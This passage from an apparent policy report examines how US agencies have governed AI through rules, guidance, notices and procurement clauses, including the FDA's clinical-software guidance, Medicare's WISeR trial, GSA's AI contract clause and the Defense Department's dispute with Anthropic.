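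Congress could have cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule in the same way in early 2025, when Republicans controlled both houses. That would have settled the rule's status within months and barred BIS from issuing a rule in "substantially the same" form without a new law. The bar might have exposed the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries to challenge in 2026.

A resolution against a rule issued under the sitting president mainly puts senators on the record. In June 2026 the Senate voted 48 to 46 against taking up a resolution to overturn a Justice Department rule on the Board of Immigration Appeals, according to ARLnow's *S.J.Res. 190* (2026). The resolution's supporters needed a majority in both houses and then a president willing to sign, whereas the court in the Amica case needed only a plaintiff with a valid claim.

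GAO's role under the CRA is advisory, and Congress can ignore its opinions. In 2025 GAO said that the permissions that let California set its own vehicle emission standards were not rules, but Congress cancelled three of them under the CRA. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* reported that a federal judge has since ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to make these permissions reviewable by Congress. Higher courts may disagree, because the CRA bars judicial review of actions taken under it. That bar also makes it difficult to sue over a rule that an agency never submitted.

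ECRA requires that two committees be notified of proposed amendments to the export regulations. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without amending the regulations, so the requirement did not apply. A committee chair can still call officials to testify or hold up the department's budget, though chairs from the president's party seldom want to.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments. The Commerce Department's inspector general can demand BIS's internal documents, interview staff and report to Congress. That could reveal who decided to leave the AI Diffusion Rule on the books for eighteen months, and why, but an inspector general cannot restore or suspend a rule. Their independence is also less secure since President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later held that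 the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

### Corrections and commitments

The AI Diffusion Rule is a good example for people who think such rules should be easy to reverse. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 favoured allies, and two European commissioners publicly objected to dividing the union on the day BIS released the rule. If Congress had set the country groups by statute, correcting them could have taken years, as it did when Congress classed satellites as weapons. Instead, BIS was able to remove the caps before they applied to anyone.

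Critics reply that a promise is worth little if one office can withdraw it without notice. Before 2025, for example, a data centre operator in Malaysia could import advanced chips without a licence. BIS then changed the rules three times in 22 months. In January 2025 it announced that the country would have a cap from May, and in May it announced that it would not apply the cap. In November 2026 it imposed a licence requirement that took effect on the day of publication and exempted companies headquartered in the United States.

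That kind of uncertainty can stop investment that would otherwise make sense. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and will be worth $1.3 billion if the owner can keep buying chips, but $0.5 billion if not. The owner puts the chance of continued access at 70 per cent, so building now has an expected profit of $60 million. If the owner instead waits a year and builds only if the government allows continued access, the expected profit is 70 per cent of $300 million, or $210 million. Even after a 10 per cent reduction for the delay, it is about $190 million. The owner therefore does better to wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

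These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much investment the reversals delayed. Enforcing the caps would have stopped some projects, so dropping them probably led to more building abroad in 2025. The harm from uncertainty also depends on how long it lasts, and in May 2025 BIS prolonged the uncertainty by promising a replacement without describing it.

Allied governments have a different concern. Japan and the Netherlands limit sales of chipmaking equipment, and their companies lose business as a result. If Washington relaxes its controls in trade talks, as it did with the Affiliates Rule, allies have less reason to ask their companies to keep giving up sales. This argument has some force, but bipartisan agreement has protected the main controls of 2022 and 2023 better than procedure could.

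A commitment can hold without being legally permanent. The United States and China have each kept their suspensions in place partly because the other could retaliate. Foreign investors cannot make a comparable threat, so they depend more on stable law.

The Affiliates Rule also shows that BIS can reverse a rule quickly and still tell companies what to expect. In 2025 it published the text that would apply during the suspension, the text that would apply afterwards, and the date of the change. The extension gave exporters much less certainty, because it came at the last moment and lasted only two months. They now have to be ready to check their customers' ownership again in January 2027, though they may learn shortly beforehand that they don't need to.

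### What outlasts a repeal

Some effects of a rule continue after an agency removes it. Chips that left the United States while BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule remain in data centres abroad, and repealing or restoring a licence requirement does not bring them back. Similarly, if a company had sent controlled model weights to a foreign data centre in that period, a later control could restrict new copies but could not reliably recover the copy already sent.

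Exporters can also still be held liable under the law in force when they shipped. ECRA gives the government five years to bring a case, so an exporter who shipped chips to a capped country without a licence in June 2025 could face an investigation until June 2030, almost a year and a half into the next presidential term. Pillsbury noted that companies could argue that they relied on BIS's press release, and it would be hard for a court to punish them for doing what the agency had said they could do. But the press release did not change the regulations, and the repeal in November 2026 did not declare earlier shipments lawful.

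The risk extends beyond the original exporter, because General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations forbids anyone to sell, finance, service or otherwise deal in an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. A bank that lends against a shipment of chips, or an engineer who repairs them, could in principle also be liable. Enforcement against them is unlikely, but a prospective buyer of the data centre in 2029 will still have to ask its lawyers about the risk.

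## Domestic agencies: when guidance works as a rule

Exporters had to plan around BIS's May 2025 press release as if it had changed the law. Domestic agencies can put people in a similar position by issuing guidance, but most lack an exemption as broad as ECRA's, so a court can strike down guidance that is in effect a binding rule.

### The legal test

*Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) is a leading case about contaminated corn. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food, drugs and medical devices, had announced that it would act against corn containing more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces. The FDA called this a statement of how it planned to use its discretion. A federal appeals court asked whether the document imposed obligations at once and whether it left officials genuinely free to decide each case. The FDA had used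 mandatory language and expected producers to obtain exceptions to exceed the limit. An optional limit would need no exceptions, so the court held that the FDA should have taken comments first.

In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the same court said the signs that a document is binding in practice include field staff treating it as controlling, enforcement cases based on it, and officials leading companies to expect a refused permit if they depart from it. The EPA's document carried a disclaimer that it was only guidance, which the judges dismissed as boilerplate.

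Agencies have more freedom when they interpret a statute. If the statute already imposes a duty, an agency may state firmly what it thinks the words mean without first taking public comments. A precise number often suggests that the agency has added a duty of its own, since nobody could derive a limit of 20 parts per billion from a ban on poisonous food.

These tests apply under the APA. The Congressional Review Act covers more documents, because GAO counts even non-binding guidance as a rule if it interprets law or sets policy. Congress can therefore cancel some documents that the agency did not have to propose first.

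### Why companies follow optional documents

Judges look mainly at how the agency behaves, but a whole industry may follow a document that officials sincerely regard as optional. The law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 officials, industry lawyers and others for a study published in 2019, and found that the pressure to comply depends largely on the company's relationship with the agency. Companies that need an agency's approval before they can sell a product seldom want to argue about its guidance. Those that deal with the same officials for years want to keep those officials' trust, and compliance staff tend to favour following official advice.

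Developers often have a financial reason to follow guidance, too. Suppose compliance would cost a developer $50,000, while ignoring the guidance would carry a 5 per cent chance of an enforcement case costing $3 million, or an expected cost of $150,000. The developer would comply even if it thought it would probably win the case.

Parrillo also found that officials often apply guidance rigidly for ordinary reasons, such as a wish to treat companies alike. An agency can therefore make guidance binding without intending to avoid public comment.

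### Software that advises doctors

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that helps doctors make decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body. It must use medical information to support a professional's decision, and the professional must be able to check the basis for its advice. If software fails any of these criteria, its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it.

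In September 2022 the FDA stated that software met the criterion on supporting decisions only if it offered a list of options. According to Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*, many developers then designed their software to show several options even when only one made medical sense. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports the same complaint from industry and policymakers. Snell & Wilmer and Covington are law firms with clients in the industry, so they are not neutral, but the claim is specific and is good evidence that a document the FDA called non-binding worked as a rule.

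The FDA published a draft for comment before issuing the 2022 guidance. In February 2023 an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the agency to withdraw the final version because it differed materially from the draft. The FDA refused in January 2025 and defended its reading, according to National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026).

A year later, on 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed the guidance without asking for comments. It kept its view that software giving a single recommendation fails the criterion, but said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unclear why the FDA had not changed its reading of the law instead. They pointed out that this approach lets the FDA withdraw the policy later.

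The new boundaries still affect how developers design their products. The FDA will not require review of a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it will if the tool predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. A developer whose tool predicts the risk over the next month has to guess whether it needs review.

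The FDA's own regulations require it to take comments before issuing major guidance, unless it decides that prior comment is not feasible or appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) found no sign that the FDA had made that decision. The law firm suggested that opponents might have grounds to sue, or that the FDA saw the changes as minor despite the way its commissioner, Marty Makary, had promoted them. A lawsuit would be difficult either way, because courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce.

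The FDA reissued its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on 29 January. The agency invited comments at any time but warned that it might not act on them until the next revision. It added that the guidance binds neither the FDA nor the public.

Makary presented the change as a way to promote AI, although the FDA did not set out a separate AI policy. The agency consulted more widely in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA was still deciding what to do about those devices, so commenters could influence the policy before developers built products around it.

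### Medicare's AI reviewers

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Doctors rarely need advance approval to treat patients under its traditional form. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, announced a six-year trial of advance approval, called WISeR, in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (1 July 2025). The trial began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine.

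Private companies use AI to help review requests for advance approval, and they receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it does not pay a claim. Licensed clinicians must make the final decision on every refusal. Doctors can skip this step, but the same companies then review the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS published its plan for the WISeR trial as a notice, without first issuing a proposal. It had time to consult, because the trial began six months later. Companies that wanted to run the reviews could apply until 25 July 2025, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors had no equivalent process, though the American Medical Association wrote to CMS on 16 July to warn that companies paid according to refusals might reject necessary care.

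Four Democratic senators asked GAO whether the notice was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The health department, which oversees CMS, replied that it was guidance and that the trial was voluntary. GAO disagreed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on 12 May, the same day as its decision on BIS's press release. Technology companies could choose whether to take part, but doctors in the six states could not avoid dealing with them. GAO had reported in 2016 that fewer than 1 per cent of claims received a manual review, whereas every claim for the selected services now goes through one of the two processes.

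CMS argued that it had not changed what Medicare covers. GAO replied that a new decision-maker can change the outcome even under the same criteria, especially if its pay depends on refusals. GAO relied partly on a 1982 case in which the appeals court in Washington held that a change in who decided certain Medicare claims substantially affected the providers.

The decision allowed Democrats to force a vote on ending the trial, but it did not require CMS to stop. On 16 July 2026 the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up their resolution (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had voted in June to cut off the trial's funding, but that bill stalled.

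Doctors would also struggle to challenge the trial in court. CMS acted under a section of the 2010 health care law that lets it test new ways of paying for care and bars judges from reviewing its choice of trials and their terms. CMS has nevertheless used notice and comment for some earlier compulsory trials, including one on hip and knee replacements that it proposed in 2015.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial. Cohen (2026) reported for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records showed widespread delays and denials. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes letters in which CMS warned four of the six contractors. In February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to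 decide within three. The Arizona contractor had sent doctors and patients no decision letters, and the Ohio contractor had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal.

Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary treatment. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks to be approved. Hospitals have an interest in the trial ending, but CMS's own letters confirm serious delays elsewhere.

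Public comment might have improved the trial, though not necessarily in the way the medical association expected. CMS did question one contractor's pattern of denials, which fits the association's warning. But most of the problems in the letters were administrative, and hospital billing staff commenting on a draft could have asked whether the contractors would be ready by January.

### The health department's two approaches

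WISeR came after a change in the health department's general policy. In 1971 the department had promised to use notice and comment even for rules on grants, benefits and contracts, which the APA exempts. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, saying that the extra procedure imposed costs and limited its flexibility. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) treats the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to avoid public participation. GAO decided in August 2025 that the withdrawal was itself a rule under the CRA, because it removed the public's right to submit information that might affect a decision.

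The withdrawal may not be why CMS skipped comment on WISeR. A separate Medicare law requires comment on rules that change a substantive legal standard for payment or benefits, and CMS maintained that it was changing only the process. The withdrawal will probably have a clearer effect on the department's grants, because its agencies can now add grant conditions on how hospitals or researchers use AI without asking for comments, unless another law requires it.

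The department took a slower route when it wrote rules for predictive software in electronic health records. In April 2023 its office for health information technology proposed requiring developers of certified records systems to give doctors information about such tools, including the data used to train them and the results of fairness tests. It took comments for about 60 days and published the final rule in January 2024. Developers had to comply from January 2025.

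The office had proposed to cover tools that worked with a developer's records system, including tools from other companies, but the final rule covered only tools the developer supplied. In December 2025, under a new administration, the office proposed removing the requirements and again invited comments.

Both this rule and the FDA guidance concern software that recommends treatment. The rule took nine months from proposal to publication, and its legal force was clear throughout. The FDA changed its policy in a day, but developers still have to guess what some of the limits are.

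### Discrimination without intent

Suppose a court uses software to recommend which defendants to hold before trial, and it recommends jail for 40 per cent of black defendants and 20 per cent of white ones, though no one intended the difference. Lawyers call such an unequal effect disparate impact. The concept matters greatly for AI because a developer may never have considered race, and intent is hard to find in a statistical model.

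Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Justice Department regulations had long applied that ban to practices with a discriminatory effect. On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) deleted those provisions in a final rule that took effect the same day, with no comment period before or after. It cited the APA's exception for grants and benefits. If the court in the example received Justice Department money, the department could previously have asked it to justify the software's results. The department must now show that the court intended to discriminate, although it may still use statistics as evidence of intent.

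The department argued that the Supreme Court had read Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination, and that the old regulations encouraged funding recipients to make decisions based on race. Hart-Curran and Kranz answer that the rule changed what counts as discrimination, which goes well beyond managing grants. As of August 2026, they had found no lawsuit challenging the rule.

The rule's effect on conduct is uncertain. Private individuals have been unable to sue under the disparate-impact regulations since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, and the department described its own enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". It made about 21,600 awards worth $19.6 billion over four years, but had just over 100 active investigations and compliance reviews under Title VI between the 2020 and 2024 financial years. It did not record how many involved disparate impact alone. The threat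 of federal action, which the rule removed, may have influenced careful recipients more than those figures suggest. The Department of Transportation has since made the same change to its own regulations.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of discrimination at work, also changed its approach through an internal instruction. In September 2025 it told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). This affects complaints about hiring software that rejects some groups more often than others. The law did not change, and workers can still sue under the section of the Act that covers employment. But they lose a government investigation they could not easily pay for themselves, so for many of them the instruction determines whether their complaint is pursued.

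### Federal statements against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement within 90 days. The statement was to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI output.

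The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. In it, the agency warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' output to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Colorado had already repealed the law against algorithmic discrimination that the FTC named, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

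The FTC did not have to consult on a policy statement, but it asked for comments until 31 July. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), Noble and Tsukayama argued that the government should not make itself the arbiter of truth. In a Techdirt opinion article, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller criticised the FTC for not naming a single deceived consumer. Another Techdirt article, *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), predicted that the commission would mostly ignore the comments but suggested that they still mattered for the record.

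If the FTC adopts such a statement, it will not override any state law, since only Congress, or an agency acting with power from Congress, can do that. The statement would instead influence companies by making them cautious. A developer required by a state to adjust its model could face a state penalty if it refused and an FTC investigation if it complied. The developer might then lobby for repeal or stop selling in that state. Even a proposed statement can make state legislators more cautious about passing a bill, although nobody has measured how many it has deterred.

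The FTC also has a reason to prefer policy statements. Since 1975 Congress has required it to follow a longer procedure than the APA's for most binding rules on deceptive practices, and policy statements avoid that procedure.

The executive order also directed the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI developers that would override conflicting state laws. Because the standard would have to bind developers, the commission could not impose it through a policy statement. It would ordinarily need to propose a rule and show that its powers over communications extend to AI models, which is doubtful.

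### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline.

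The accord's call for standards does not by itself give outsiders a legal right to comment on them. The APA does not cover the president's own actions, and companies may make voluntary promises however they like. Outsiders' rights depend on who drafts the standards. If officials ask a committee that includes company staff for joint advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 may require open meetings and a balanced membership, though courts have read that law narrowly. If an agency wrote the standards and made them compulsory, it would ordinarily have to propose them for public comment first.

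A 60-day comment period that began on the day of the Reuters report would end on 1 February, one day after the standards are due. The White House could still publish a draft for two or three weeks of comment, which would let independent auditors and smaller developers point out unworkable definitions.

Even without a new law, the standards could become hard to refuse. A company that publicly promises to meet them and then fails could face an FTC case for deception. Customers and insurers might start to ask for compliance, and the Office of Management and Budget could write the standards into its purchasing memos. Smaller developers would then have to meet requirements that six large competitors had accepted and perhaps helped write.

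### Which documents worked as rules

| Document | Formal type | Public comment | Did it work as a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on clinical software, 2022 | Guidance | On an earlier draft | Yes. Developers reportedly added options to avoid regulation |
| FDA revision, January 2026 | Guidance | None before; open afterwards, with no promise to act | Partly. It tells developers which products they can sell without review, but the FDA can withdraw it |
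| Medicare's WISeR notice, 2025 | Notice | No formal period | Yes. Doctors in six states cannot avoid it |
| Health records rule, 2024 | Final rule | About 60 days beforehand | Yes, openly |
| Title VI rule, December 2025 | Final rule | None | Yes in law; its effect on conduct is uncertain |
| FTC statement on AI accuracy, July 2026 | Proposed policy statement | 30 days | Not as a proposal |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments | Not required | Too early to tell |

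The evidence that guidance works as a rule is strongest for the Medicare notice, because it does not depend on companies' accounts of their own motives. CMS told its payment contractors to follow the reviewers' decisions, and a doctor who ignores the process does not get paid. The FDA's 2022 guidance is a harder case legally. Developers followed it, but the FDA could argue that it was only interpreting Congress's four criteria and that developers were avoiding a duty already in the statute. A court could accept that argument even if every developer had added a second option to its software.

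## When a purchasing term governs an industry

Software developers followed the FDA's guidance because they needed the agency's permission to sell, whereas companies accept the government's contract terms because they want its business. Officials can therefore change how an industry behaves by changing what they agree to buy, without issuing a regulation.

One view is that setting such terms is an ordinary part of buying things. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers and set its terms. An agency that puts citizens' records into an AI system has good reason to ask what the supplier will do with them. Nobody has a right to a federal contract, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell elsewhere.

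The opposing view is that the federal government has a size and powers that no ordinary customer has. Federal agencies spend roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, and they can use national security law to stop other companies from using a supplier in their government work. The Constitution already treats agencies differently from private buyers. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that a public body generally may not end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking out on public matters.

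Courts have sometimes had to decide whether a government was buying or regulating. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the state was regulating, because it wanted to deter violations, not to get better goods. Ten years later a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced strikers, for much the same reason. Both decisions rested on a conflict with a detailed labour statute, and Congress has passed nothing comparable on AI, so they would not settle an AI case. But they suggest asking whether a term governs the product the agency is buying or the supplier's conduct towards everyone else.

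### How a term spreads

The APA's exception for contracts lets agencies set purchasing terms without a comment stage. These terms can also affect companies that never signed them. One way is through a "flow-down" clause, which requires the main contractor to put the same terms in its contracts with subcontractors. Suppose a consulting firm sells a department a chatbot that runs on another company's model in a third company's data centre. The other two companies have no contract with the department, but the consulting firm cannot comply unless they accept the terms too. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, described a federal proposal that would have affected companies in this position.

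A supplier may also apply a government term to its private customers. Suppose a company earns $900 million a year from private customers and $100 million from agencies, and the agencies want its software to behave differently. Maintaining a separate government version would cost $30 million a year. Changing the software for everyone is cheaper if the company would lose $10 million in private sales, but not if it would lose $50 million. Terms that private customers barely notice are therefore the most likely to spread.

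Large AI developers can afford to make separate versions for the government. In 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov and Anthropic launched Claude Gov. Smaller suppliers may have to choose between changing their only product and giving up federal sales.

Private buyers can also copy the government's terms without any legal pressure. One blogger, Zava (2026), recommends in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that companies borrow a federal clause that gives the buyer access to a replacement model, and a chance to test it, before the old one disappears.

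Some military AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which are not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Congress lets the Defense Department and certain other agencies sign these agreements, partly to attract companies that would refuse the standard terms. The two sides negotiate nearly everything, including how they will settle disputes, and outsiders have no standard clause to comment on.

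### From White House memos to a draft clause

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the White House, set much of the policy in memos. In April 2025 it told agencies to maximise their use of American AI, avoid dependence on a single supplier and stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In July President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning they should be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's guidance that December imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). OMB's memos are instructions to agencies, so they affect companies only when an agency writes them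 into a contract.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, added its own condition. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. He also told officials to choose models without "usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military uses. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that this wording could cover the safeguards built into a model as well as the terms of its contract.

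On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use to place orders, published a draft clause for civilian purchases. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier would not have had to retrain its model. The clause would also have barred suppliers from training AI models on government data.

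GSA's draft turned OMB's preference for American products into a ban on any AI component that a foreign company had made, developed or controlled. Read literally, the ban would have excluded almost every AI system on the market, because developers everywhere use open-source software from many countries.

GSA planned to add the clause to all new and existing contracts under its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across the government buy from, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). GSA makes such changes through a "mass modification", a single change sent to every contractor in the programme. Contractors would have 60 days to accept it, and the law firm Bradley (2026) advised clients to negotiate during that time, because a company that accepted without analysis would probably lose the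 chance to negotiate.

### Two drafts and a final text

GSA first gave companies two weeks to comment, until 20 March. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that the agency was using its process for updating Schedule contracts instead of ordinary notice and comment. After industry asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update. Commenters could post under the announcement or send an email. GSA (2026) promised to consider their comments but not to issue a formal response.

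GSA consulted more formally on the revised draft. It published *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) in the Federal Register on 17 June, opened a public docket for 47 days and held a listening session in July. Crowell & Moring and Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the two drafts:

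| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, unless its role is incidental or it is part of a common product such as a word processor |
| Licence | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Only for the work in the contract, and only for commercially available features |
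| Refusals | The system may not refuse because of the supplier's own policies | Term removed |
| Foreign components | Banned | Contractors must maximise their use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components are acceptable if they add no security risk |
| Termination for breaking the "unbiased AI" principles | The supplier pays reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap | The supplier pays only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice, up to a cap |
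| Trade secrets | No express protection | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| "Unbiased AI" duty | The supplier must make "commercial efforts" to comply | The supplier must ensure compliance |
| Changes for a single order | The two sides may agree to revise several parts | Changes need the contracting officer's written authorisation |

The June draft was stricter in places, as the last two rows show. Pullin and colleagues noted that a contractor could no longer excuse a biased answer by pointing to its AI provider's usual commercial practices.

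GSA had received more than 75 comments by August. Palantir, which sells software to the military and civilian agencies, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency lacked the authority to make one for the whole government (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia objected that the flow-down terms would shut out publishers of open models, who may never see government data and often have no relationship with the government. Companies also warned that they might sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts, which limits GSA's power as a buyer.

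GSA issued the final text at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the main changes from June:

- The clause applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor uses AI internally. It now expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features.
- Most of the "unbiased AI" language has gone. Suppliers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty.
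- A supplier's decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25 per cent of the affected order, so a supplier with a $4 million order would pay at most $1 million.
- Flow-down duties reach subcontractors only if they handle government data.
- The government may suspend use of a model "at any time". Under both drafts, it could suspend use until the supplier had fixed performance problems.

The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule programme on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Legally it is a "class deviation", an authorised departure from GSA's standing purchasing rules, and it will last until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. GSA has promised to take public comment during that rulemaking but has given no date. For suppliers, the clause therefore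 works much like an interim final rule, although GSA consulted twice before issuing it.

### What the comments changed

Some of the final wording closely follows particular comments. Nvidia had argued that obligations should follow the data rather than the model's authorship, and the new limit on flow-down duties does that. Tillipman suggested at the July session that GSA protect a record if it arose from government use of AI and revealed how the government operates, even if no single record did so alone. GSA's definition of "government usage context" uses nearly the same test, as Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'*. Four advocacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had objected to the "unbiased AI" requirements.

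GSA published no point-by-point reply to the comments, so the link between them and its changes is an inference. The inference is stronger than for BIS's chip rules because GSA revised the clause before it became mandatory, and anyone can compare the successive texts. By April, a court had also ruled against the government in a dispute over similar contract terms, which may have made the "any lawful purpose" licence less attractive.

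The clause drew at least five times as many comments as the December 2024 chip rule, which drew 13, though few voters had heard of either. Suppliers had reason to respond, since GSA was about to ask each of them to accept the text, and their lawyers publicised it within days. This suggests that a rule can get useful scrutiny without wide public attention if the people who must comply with it have time to read a draft.

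Organised business gained the most, as theories of quiet politics would predict, but GSA refused to withdraw the clause. It exempted fully open models from the foreign-control terms that contractors must pass down, but not models whose developers publish only the weights, although Nvidia had defended those too. The advocacy groups also gained, because they and the companies wanted the same thing on political neutrality.

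Comments had less effect on policies that came from the White House. Suppliers must still hand over documents on their bias testing if the government asks, and agencies may still check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which also objected, thought officials could still use the duty of objectivity to pressure a supplier, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

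### The Anthropic dispute

The Defense Department imposed its own "any lawful use" policy without a public draft. In July 2025 it had awarded Anthropic a two-year other transaction agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's Claude models also ran on classified networks through Palantir's software. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the appeals court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

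On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced that the company was a risk to the military's supply chain, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

Hegseth made his formal determination afterwards, on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that a further determination, also dated 3 March, did not arrive until 19 March. On 6 March, the day GSA published its first draft clause, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

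Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One was a defence purchasing statute, which Anthropic challenged in a federal court in California. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed amid concern about Chinese and Russian technology companies. Challenges to decisions under the 2018 Act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog noted that the department had invoked this rarely used law when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

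The courts reached opposite results:

| Date in 2026 | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Temporarily blocked the designation | – |
| April | – | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act |
| August | Ruled for Anthropic, finding unconstitutional retaliation for its speech | – |
| 25 September | – | Upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1 |
| 13 October | – | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

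The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". The appeals court in Washington put more weight on the needs of the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained", and was reluctant to manage how the department bought AI during a war, as MeriTalk reported. In September the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that using Claude in its systems posed a security risk, and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

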